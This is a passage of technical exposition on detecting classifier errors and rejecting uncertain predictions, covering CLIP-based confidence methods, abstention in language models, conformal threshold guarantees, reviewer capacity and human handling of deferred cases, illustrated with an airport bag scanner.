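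To make a classifier, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a knife". CLIP compares the image's embedding v with each text's embedding tₖ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

sₖ = (v · tₖ) / (‖v‖ × ‖tₖ‖)

CLIP predicts the class with the highest similarity. To get probabilities, it divides the similarities by a temperature T learned during training, about 0.01, and applies softmax. The highest probability is the MSP, as in any other classifier.

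This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images of the classes. An airport could add ceramic knives to its scanner's list by typing the words. But CLIP does badly on kinds of images that rarely appear with captions on the internet. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy was 35.8% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land. The MSP detected the errors with an AUROC of only 0.641. X-ray images of luggage may well cause similar problems.

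### Learning a prompt from a few images

The text that describes a class is called a prompt, and its wording affects accuracy. Prompt learning replaces words such as "a photo of a" with lists of numbers and adjusts them until the correct class scores highest on a few labelled images. Both of CLIP's networks stay unchanged. On ImageNet, using 16 images per class takes 16,000 labelled images, or about 1% of the training set.

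Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, adapted prompt learning to error detection. Their method, FSMisD, rests on the idea that a piece of an image showing little of the object deserves low confidence. For each training image, it takes three steps:

1. Cut out several random crops and measure how similar each is to the prompt for the image's class.
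2. Use the most similar crop as an ordinary example of the class.
3. Use the least similar crop as a stand-in for an image that the classifier would get wrong.

If a photograph shows a knife on a coat, the most similar crop might contain the blade and the least similar one only fabric.

FSMisD also learns several negative prompts, which contain no class name and serve as a destination for the least similar crops. Training combines three losses:

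- The classification loss is the usual training loss, computed on the most similar crop.
- The negative loss pushes the class prompts away from the least similar crop and draws the negative prompts towards it. If N is the sum of exp(similarity / T) over the negative prompts and C is the same sum over the classes, the loss is −ln(N / (N + C)). It is 0.69 when the negative prompts have half of the total and 0.11 when they have nine tenths.
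- The orthogonality loss is the average similarity between pairs of negative prompts. Lowering it stops them from all becoming alike.

total loss = classification loss + 5 × negative loss + 0.5 × orthogonality loss

In use, the system ignores the negative prompts and computes the MSP over the real classes.

### Two thirds of the errors still pass

Zeng and colleagues compared FSMisD with CoOp, the standard form of prompt learning, on ImageNet:

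| Method | Images per class | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 1 | 68.59% | 0.8158 | 70.53% |
| FSMisD | 1 | 68.99% | 0.8185 | 70.78% |
| CoOp | 4 | 69.72% | 0.8224 | 70.32% |
| FSMisD | 4 | 70.09% | 0.8254 | 70.08% |
| CoOp | 16 | 71.44% | 0.8283 | 69.44% |
| FSMisD | 16 | 72.01% | 0.8307 | 67.65% |

With 16 images per class, FSMisD makes about 14,000 errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions would also accept about 9,500 of those errors, so about 22% of the accepted predictions would be wrong, compared with 28% without rejection. CoOp would accept about 450 more errors, and nearly half of that difference comes from its lower accuracy.

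It is also unclear how much the new losses contribute. With four images per class, training on the classification loss alone gave an AUROC of 0.8241. Adding the negative loss, the central idea of the method, lowered it slightly to 0.8225, and it rose to 0.8254 only when Zeng and colleagues also added the orthogonality loss. The net gain over the classification loss alone, 0.0013, is smaller than the 0.0017 gap between their two versions of ordinary prompt learning, CoOp (0.8224) and the classification loss alone.

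Using crops as the low-confidence examples mattered somewhat. When Zeng and colleagues instead added noise to images or blanked out patches, AUROC fell below that of the classification loss alone.

On CIFAR-10, FSMisD had a lower AUROC (0.9306) than FMFP, the flat-minima method from the last section (0.9481), but it accepted slightly fewer errors at the 95% threshold (29.06% compared with 31.65%). FSMisD needs far fewer labelled images, which helps when they are expensive, but CLIP's training used much more data than CIFAR-10 contains.

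### What the softmax temperature does to the baseline

Learning a prompt seems to help much more when the baseline is zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.697 and an FPR95 of 81.5% for zero-shot CLIP, while Lafon and colleagues report 0.810 and 73.0% for the same CLIP network, ViT-B/16.

The softmax temperature probably explains most of this difference. Lafon and colleagues used the temperature from CLIP's training, while Zeng and colleagues set T to 1 by default. Because cosine similarities never leave the range from −1 to 1, dividing them by 1 leaves all the probabilities close together. With 1,000 classes, the MSP can then never exceed 0.7%, even for a perfect match. Two bags show how this changes the ranking:

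| Bag | Similarities (clear, knife, gun) | MSP at T = 0.01 | MSP at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.27, 0.26, 0.18 | 0.731 | 0.344 |
| E | 0.25, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.909 | 0.340 |

As with bags A to C earlier, a close competitor lowers the confidence much less at the higher temperature.

Neither group tested this explanation, and other differences in their set-ups could contribute. Lafon and colleagues did find that fitting a new temperature hardly changed AUROC for a smaller CLIP network (0.807 compared with 0.808). But a temperature fitted for calibration must produce probabilities near CLIP's actual accuracy, so it cannot be close to 1.

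If the temperature is the cause, an operator can get most of the improvement over zero-shot CLIP without any labelled images by keeping the original temperature. This gives an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.831 for FSMisD with 16 images per class. A better pre-trained model can help more. In the tests by Lafon and colleagues, the MSP of SigLIP, a larger model, had a zero-shot AUROC of 0.868 and an FPR95 of 64.1%.

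### Learning from CLIP's errors

Several newer methods compute a better confidence score for a classifier without changing the classifier itself. ViLU trains a second network to predict CLIP's errors. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trains an error predictor on partly interpretable features. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MA-PaPSP, which requires no training and compares each new image with a large collection of captioned images.

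| Method | What it trains | Data it uses | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLU | a network that predicts errors | labelled images from the task | ImageNet AUROC from 0.810 (MSP) to 0.903 |
| FailSAE | a feature extractor and an error predictor | labelled images, some corrupted or attacked | ImageNet AUROC from 0.776 (best rival tested) to 0.814 |
| MA-PaPSP | nothing | about 15 million captioned images | AURC on pet photographs from 0.169 (no memory) to 0.114 |

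The gains can't be compared directly because the tests and baselines differ. ViLU's gain is the most impressive because it cut FPR95 from the MSP's 73.0% to 44.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test.

ViLU's network estimates the chance that CLIP is wrong from three embeddings: the image's, the predicted class's, and a weighted mixture of all the class embeddings, with more weight on those relevant to the image. In an ablation with a smaller CLIP network, the image embedding alone gave an AUROC of 0.787 on ImageNet, below the MSP's 0.808. Adding the predicted class's embedding raised ViLU's AUROC to 0.888, and adding the mixture raised it to 0.895. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the network compare the image with CLIP's predicted label.

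ViLU also avoids ConfidNet's shortage of errors to learn from. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so it misclassifies the training images about as often as new ones. Its accuracy is about two thirds, so ViLU can train on more than 400,000 errors.

A weapon detector would supply far fewer. ViLU compensates for rare errors by multiplying their loss by a weight:

w = ln(1 + correct predictions / errors)

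The weight w grows slowly as accuracy rises. It is 1.2 when 70% of predictions are right and only 6.9 when 99.9% are right. In the second case, correct predictions outnumber errors by 999 to 1, so they could still dominate training.

The labels also have to come from the target task. When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on 12 million captioned web images and tested it on 12 other datasets, its average FPR95 was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the MSP. It did worse than the MSP on four of the datasets, including one of car models (84.1% compared with 73.4%). Even on ImageNet, ViLU needed about 2.5% of the training images to overtake the MSP, or roughly 32 per class, which is twice the most that FSMisD used.

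Methods from earlier sections did not transfer well to CLIP. On ImageNet, DOCTOR had an AUROC of 0.803 and REL-U had an AUROC of 0.751, both below the MSP's.

### Interpretable features

FailSAE uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one image. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as acoustic guitars or pool tables. FailSAE computes 49,152 features for each image, keeps the 300 most active, and feeds them to a small network. That network classifies each prediction as correct, wrong on an ordinary image, wrong on a corrupted image, or wrong because of an attack.

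The last stage, which trained the features together with the error predictor, raised AUROC on ImageNet from 0.702 to 0.814. Ma and colleagues also found that class-specific features were less common when CLIP was wrong. Of the 1,000 most frequently active features, 703 were class-specific for correct predictions and 586 for errors on ordinary images. A reviewer could use such features to see what the model responded to.

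It is hard to tell whether FailSAE is a good detector. Ma and colleagues did not compare it with the MSP or ViLU, and their test mixes clean images with corrupted and attacked ones, so its AUROC cannot be compared with ViLU's. FailSAE's error predictor receives only image features. Adding the predicted class might improve it, since doing so helped ViLU so much. On CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 network, FailSAE's AUROC on ImageNet was only 0.709.

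### Comparing an image with stored examples

Another weakness of CLIP's similarity scores is that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, so the distance between an image and a class name partly reflects the gap between those regions. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) therefore compare images with images in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*. They reduce each embedding to 128 numbers and fit a bell-shaped distribution to about ten or more labelled images of each class. They then calculate a new image's likelihood under each distribution and convert the results into shares that add up to 1. The confidence score is the average of the MSP and the predicted class's share. If CLIP gives "clear" a probability of 0.80 but the image fits the "clear" distribution poorly and gets a share of 0.10, the score is 0.45.

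Lin and colleagues report that the method's AUROC was 4% to 23% higher than the next best method's on five datasets. The method requires no training, but it assumes that new images come from the same source as the stored ones. It could suit an airport that has a few labelled images of each kind of weapon from its own machines.

MA-PaPSP stores captions along with the images. It finds the stored images most similar to the new one, averages the embeddings of their captions, and compares this average with the text of the predicted class and of the alternatives. If the closest stored images have captions about knives, a prediction of "umbrella" gets a low score. The check can use a different pre-trained model from the one that made the prediction, so it also works for a vendor's detector that outputs only a label.

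Its value depends on what is in the memory. The table gives AURC for two datasets with different collections:

| Stored images | Pet photographs | Human actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 0.113 |
| About 15 million general images | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| Training images from the same dataset | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Photographs of flowers | 0.228 | 0.232 |

Sarkar and colleagues got their best results on both with images of the right classes, while an unrelated collection gave worse results than no collection at all. A collection of holiday photographs would probably work poorly for checking a classifier's predictions on X-ray images.

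### Confidence in generated answers

A generative model, such as those behind chatbots, can also act as a classifier. The operator shows it an image, lists the classes and asks for one of them. Because the answer is text, there is no single logit for each class, but there are several other ways to compute a confidence score:

- Token probability uses the probabilities of the pieces of text, called tokens, that make up the answer. Multiplying them penalises long names. An answer of one token with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9, while an answer of three such tokens scores 0.73. Averaging the logarithms avoids this.
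- Stated confidence comes from asking the model how sure it is. A variant called P(True) asks whether the answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "true".
- Semantic entropy comes from asking the same question several times. It groups answers that mean the same, such as "gun" and "firearm", and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.
- A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer is right. It needs answers that people have already marked, and access to the model's internals, which a customer of an online service usually lacks.

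*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with token probabilities on six language models. It scored the resulting decisions to accept or reject answers from 0, if every decision was wrong, to 1, if every decision was right. With a cut-off of 0.9, rejecting a wrong answer counts nine times as much as accepting a right one. Chow's rule strikes the same balance when a review is treated as a tenth as bad as an error.

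On MMLU's exam questions, for cut-offs above two thirds, raw token probabilities scored 0.54 and the best probe scored 0.80. But correcting the token probabilities with labelled examples raised their score to 0.74 without access to the model's internals. On summaries of scientific papers, the raw probabilities and the probes both scored 0.92.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a language model to say that it does not know. TruthRL, for example, gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) examines why such training lowers the error rate among the answers a model gives. Training can make the model produce fewer wrong answers, or it can make the model better at choosing which answers to withhold.

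Their formula separates the two effects at any coverage c:

selective risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original error rate on all questions. A is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the model originally answered wrongly.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it withholds 30 answers, 24 of which would have been wrong, and corrects five other errors. It then has 11 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 16%. If it had withheld the same answers without correcting any errors, 16 would remain and the risk would be 23%.

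Zhang and colleagues compared three language models trained with TruthRL to the same models without that training, on three sets of factual questions. They set a threshold for each model without TruthRL so that it answered as many questions as its trained version. The model had got wrong 59.5% of the questions left unanswered using token probability, 84.6% of those left unanswered using semantic entropy, and 84.3% of those left unanswered with TruthRL. TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at selecting which answers to withhold, so its lower error rate came from answering more questions correctly. Feng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers with a built-in reject option.

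This suggests a simpler approach, which is to train the model only to answer correctly and then use a separate confidence score to reject answers. With a probe as the score, this approach had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons at equal coverage, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. It also lets the operator change the rejection threshold at any time. In contrast, changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining the model moved its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

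However, training a model to be more accurate can make existing confidence scores worse at detecting its errors. For Llama 3.1, one of the models tested, the AUROC of token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. An operator should therefore retest the confidence score whenever the vendor updates the model, even if the update makes it more accurate. The models in these experiments had only seven or eight billion parameters and answered trivia questions, so the results may differ for larger models or for images.

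### Errors that remain in the strongest models

Error detection may still be necessary even though the best models of late 2026 make few mistakes on many tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

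The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each. That chance averaged 85.8% across the five models and was highest, at 92.4%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. But a scanner that mislabels only one bag in 1,000 still makes ten errors a day at an airport that scans 10,000 bags daily.

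Some of the remaining errors are hard to detect by asking the model the same question again. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries and had a 2.1% chance of failing the same question four times in a row, so if it got a question wrong once, it was almost certain to get it wrong again. Semantic entropy would miss these errors unless the wrong answers differed. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

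Asking a different model may not help detect an error, because models can fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed answers, and the other three variants together accounted for 11.

The models also do not reliably express doubt when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to label wrong answers, and it found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the cases it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second labelling model found less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order. Correct answers were not labelled, so we cannot tell from these figures whether models hedge more often when they are wrong. But a system that flagged only hedged answers would miss most of the errors from all three companies' models.

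The errors are also concentrated in the kind of task that security cameras and scanners perform. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and in 16% of the cases examined the problem involved a partly hidden or overlapped object. More computation helped little on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision.

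People make different mistakes from the models. Individual raters correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test, a lower share than the best models achieved in a single try. But among all the candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual ones, where the models were weakest. A person may therefore catch visual errors that a second model would repeat, although Kelly and colleagues did not test people checking the models' answers.

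## Setting the threshold and handling rejected inputs

A confidence score only ranks predictions. To use it, an operator has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to inputs that score below it.

Suppose an airport wants at most 1% errors among the labels its scanner assigns without review. If it sorts some labelled bags by confidence and lowers the threshold until the observed error rate reaches 1%, the true error rate may still be higher. For example, a scanner that makes five errors on 1,000 accepted bags could easily have a true error rate of 1%, twice the observed rate. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that meets the target makes this problem worse, because the search favours thresholds at which the sample happened to contain few errors.

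### A threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure that allows for both problems. It relies on an upper bound, b, for the true error rate. If the classifier makes k errors on n accepted examples, b is the solution of:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds with 95% confidence. For five errors in 1,000, the bound is 1.05%, so the airport could not yet claim to meet its limit.

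The procedure then searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target:

1. Sort the m labelled examples by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them, and compute the bound. Use δ divided by the number of steps in the search, to allow for trying several thresholds.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
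4. Stop after about log₂ m steps, and report the last threshold with its bound.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this with the MSP as the score and a confidence of 99.9%. They used about 5,000 labelled images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet, and measured the results on other images:

| Dataset and network | Error limit | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
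| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |

The error rate stayed within the limit each time, but when the limit was strict and the task was hard, the classifier rejected most images and left them for someone else to classify. The procedure works with any classifier and any confidence score, although the final bound may be far from the target if the score ranks errors badly.

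It does assume that the labelled examples and the later inputs are independent draws from the same source, which can fail as soon as a system reaches a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography system at 12 sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed resetting.

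### How many labelled cases it takes

If the classifier makes no errors on the n accepted examples, the equation for the bound reduces to:

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is approximately b = 3/n, the rule used earlier for missed guns and aircraft failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted prediction in 10,000 is wrong, an operator therefore needs about 30,000 labelled cases without an error. Each error raises the number:

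| Errors found | Accepted cases needed to show fewer than 1 error in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A classifier can meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true error rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. For a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 600,000.

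These figures apply to a threshold the operator fixed beforehand. Searching for the threshold on the same examples raises the bound. With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps, and dividing δ by 13 raises the bound from 3/n to about 5.6/n. The operator can avoid this increase by choosing the threshold on one set of examples and testing it on another.

Labelling security data is also slow. If an officer takes five minutes to open, check and repack a bag, 30,000 bags take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Only accepted bags count towards the 30,000, so at 80% coverage the airport would have to label 37,500.

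In weapon screening, even passing this kind of test would prove little. If one person in 100,000 is armed, a detector that never raises an alarm would probably pass a test for an error rate of at most one in 10,000. The operator instead needs a limit on the share of weapons that get through.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple way to set such a limit. For the bag scanner, it has three steps:

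1. Send n bags containing dummy weapons through the scanner.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the misses, which are the bags that the scanner labels "clear" with a confidence above the cut-off.
3. Choose the lowest cut-off at which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is no larger than the limit, α.

With 500 dummy weapons and a limit of 1%, the airport can allow four misses, because 5/501 is just under 0.01. The general rule replaces misses with any measure of harm whose largest possible value is B:

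n/(n + 1) × average harm + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term treats the next bag as the worst possible case. The method requires that raising the cut-off never increases the harm from any bag. Missed weapons meet this condition because a higher cut-off only sends more bags to review.

The 1% limit also assumes that the next weapon is exchangeable with the test weapons, meaning that every order of the test bags and the new bag is equally likely. A smuggler who picks a weapon and hides it where the scanner performs badly breaks this assumption. The limit therefore applies only to weapons that are like the airport's dummies and are packed the way its testers packed them.

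The guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's because it limits only the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of test bags. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to marking tumours in images, with a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many single runs exceeded 10%. But the method needs fewer examples. For a limit of one in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 test weapons, compared with 30,000 for 95% confidence.

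### Limits on the error rate among accepted predictions

The basic method doesn't work for selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, because selective risk can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. In the earlier ten-bag example, it rose from 0.20 with five bags accepted to 0.25 with four. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when risk can rise in this way, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount.

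*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adds a correction that grows with how much removing a single labelled example can move the threshold. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was 0.006, so the operator would aim for an error rate of 9.4% instead of 10%. This raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above it. But Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the data and has not proved that this estimate is always large enough.

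*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a more cautious option that scans the thresholds and uses the same kind of upper bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv. In Angelopoulos's test, a method of this type rejected more images than necessary, and its threshold varied more from sample to sample.

An operator can also limit generalised risk, which is the number of errors on accepted inputs divided by the number of all inputs. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, provide guarantees for both this measure and selective risk, which divides the same errors by accepted inputs only. Suppose an airport scans 10,000 bags a day and sets a limit of one in 1,000. Under generalised risk, the scanner may average ten errors a day on accepted bags, whether it accepts 9,000 bags or only 100. This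 suits an operator who wants to cap total harm. Under selective risk, the scanner may average nine errors a day if it accepts 9,000 bags and one every ten days if it accepts 100. Bai and Jin's method can also weight errors by severity, so a missed gun can count for more than a missed penknife.

Some researchers also use conformal prediction in a way that resembles a reject option. Conformal prediction usually gives each input a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A system could accept only inputs whose set has a single label. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the 90% guarantee applies to all inputs taken together, not to the single-label ones alone. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses separate thresholds for accepting an input and for the size of its label set.

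### Separate thresholds for "threat" and "no threat"

A single confidence threshold treats both labels alike. A two-class scanner that accepts any prediction with a confidence of at least 0.90 clears every bag with a weapon probability of up to 0.10. With the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, "clear" needed a confidence of 0.999 and "gun" only 0.80. The scanner should therefore clear bags with a weapon probability of up to 0.001, raise an alert at 0.80 or above, and send the rest to review.

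Since a network's probabilities are unreliable, the operator has to set both limits from data. The operator needs dummy weapons to set the lower limit, which depends on how weapons score, but can set the upper limit from the scores of harmless bags, which are plentiful. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 harmless bags without a false alert show that the false-alert rate is below 0.1%. A limit on overall error doesn't distinguish missed weapons from false alerts, and Geifman and El-Yaniv listed separate control of false positives and false negatives as an open problem.

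Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used two limits to sort photographs from automatic wildlife cameras into those with and without animals. Their system sent an image to a person when:

θ₁ ≤ score ≤ θ₂

They tested many pairs of limits on labelled images and looked for the pair that gave people and model the highest combined accuracy, subject to a cap on the share of images sent to people. Their chosen system sent about 1% of images to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and on only 57.7% of those it sent to people.

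Bondi and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the monthly review work at one site from 109,000 images to about 1,000, and from 302 hours to three. The saving in hours looks too large. They get 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every image, but they also estimate that an easy image takes one second. If so, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours.

### How review capacity limits rejection

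Suppose a checkpoint scans 600 bags an hour and has one officer for reviews, which take two minutes on average. The officer can review 30 bags an hour, or 5% of the total. It might seem that the threshold can safely reject 5%, but bags don't arrive at regular intervals and some reviews take longer than others. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely (an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review starts is:

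wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the officer's time taken up by reviews.

| Bags rejected | Reviews per hour | Officer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 4% | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 4.5% | 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 5% | 30 | 100% | grows without limit |

A second officer would cut the average wait at 5% to about 40 seconds. Staffing has to match the busiest period, since a queue that builds up at 7 a.m. delays passengers even if the officers are idle by noon. The Transportation Research Board's *Airport Passenger Terminal Planning and Design* similarly starts its baggage-screening calculations from the number of passengers checking in during the peak hour.

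The capacity limit can conflict with the safety limit. If meeting the safety limit on the dummy weapons requires a threshold that rejects 6% of bags, one officer can't keep up. The airport then has to hire another officer, find a score that ranks weapons better, slow the line or accept more misses. Staff who lower the threshold during a rush are accepting more misses, and the guarantee calculated for the old threshold no longer applies.

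### Where a rejected input goes

Most systems send rejected inputs to a person. At British airports, electronic passport gates compare a live photograph of the traveller with the one on the passport's chip. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 2023) counted 293 gates at 21 UK ports of entry. Travellers who can't get through go to a Border Force officer. The reason may be a poor face match, but the government's guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, also lists questions about travel documents, nationality and permission to enter.

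A second sensor can settle some cases before they reach a person. If a bag's X-ray image is unclear, a chemical swab can test the bag for explosives. The swab helps because it measures something the X-ray doesn't. If a laptop hid an object in the first X-ray, a second one from the same angle would probably not show it either.

When there is no time for either, the system needs a safe default. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues describe a design for automated driving in which a monitor isolates the neural network after detecting a fault and switches to a verified fallback. They recommend reporting the share of inputs with confident, correct predictions alongside the share with confident errors, since a car that is always in fallback mode is safe but useless. In security, the default may be to lock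 a door or quarantine a file, but neither is always safe. People may need the door in a fire, and a faulty McAfee update in 2010 disabled computers by removing a file that Windows needs.

*READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, points out that the share of cases a system defers reveals nothing about what happens to them afterwards. The error rate of the whole system includes the reviewers' mistakes:

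total errors = accepted errors + rejected inputs × reviewers' error rate

If a scanner classifies 9,600 of 10,000 bags itself with ten errors, and officers misjudge 10% of the 400 it sends to them, the total is 50 errors, 40 of them made by officers. Officers' error rate on ordinary bags is a poor estimate of their error rate on rejected bags, which are harder to judge.

### How people judge deferred cases

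Two experiments found that people judge a deferred case differently than they would if no AI were involved, although simulations of deferral usually assume they don't.

Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 wildlife photographs that the model had deferred. Half contained animals, and the model was right on half. Each photograph came with one of four messages:

- With no information about the model, people were right 58.4% of the time.
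- When they learned only that the model had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%.
- Adding the model's prediction hurt. Across the two conditions that included it, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 60.2% across the two that did not.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions influenced them more than right ones. Seeing the prediction without the deferral message raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. People also tended to fail on the same images as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than guessing.

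In a study of 259 American clinicians, a deferral message made one kind of error more common. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition had its own treatment. An AI model gave a prediction for each condition. For one group of clinicians, it withheld the wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The results for the conditions with withheld predictions were:

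| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by two points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

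Jabbour and colleagues also used a more accurate deferral rule than would be available in practice. They used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the withheld predictions were right. Deferral based on a real confidence score would show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones.

For a bag scanner, the equivalent of a missed treatment is a missed weapon. An officer who sees "laptop: harmless" next to a blank for "knife" may assume there is no knife. Both experiments suggest that it is safer to tell the officer that the scanner could not classify the bag and that a weapon is still possible, without showing the scanner's prediction. However, neither experiment tested an officer's usual situation, in which almost every deferred bag is harmless. The message also has to be hard to miss, as the overlooked cancellation at Kenwood High School showed.

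### Deferral in German breast screening

The largest trial of a deferring classifier is PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast cancer screening programme. It tested a system that labelled mammograms normal or suspicious when it was confident and gave no prediction for the rest. Two radiologists read every mammogram regardless, and the suspicious label served as a safety net for cancers that a radiologist might overlook. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the study, which involved 119 radiologists at 12 sites.

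Of 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 had a mammogram read with AI, according to the review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and roughly 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They also called back a smaller share of women for further tests when they used AI.

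These results show that a system can withhold predictions on uncertain cases in routine use without lowering overall detection. The study could not measure how much withholding predictions contributed to the results, because it did not include a version that gave a prediction for every mammogram. PRAIM was also observational, so differences between the two groups of women may have affected the results.

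### Rejection can widen gaps between groups

Rejecting uncertain predictions usually raises average accuracy, but it can help some groups of people much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text. In each, the classifier had learned a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so an X-ray classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

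On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, rejecting half the inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the classifier identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier rejected more inputs, because its most confident predictions for that group were the most likely to be wrong.

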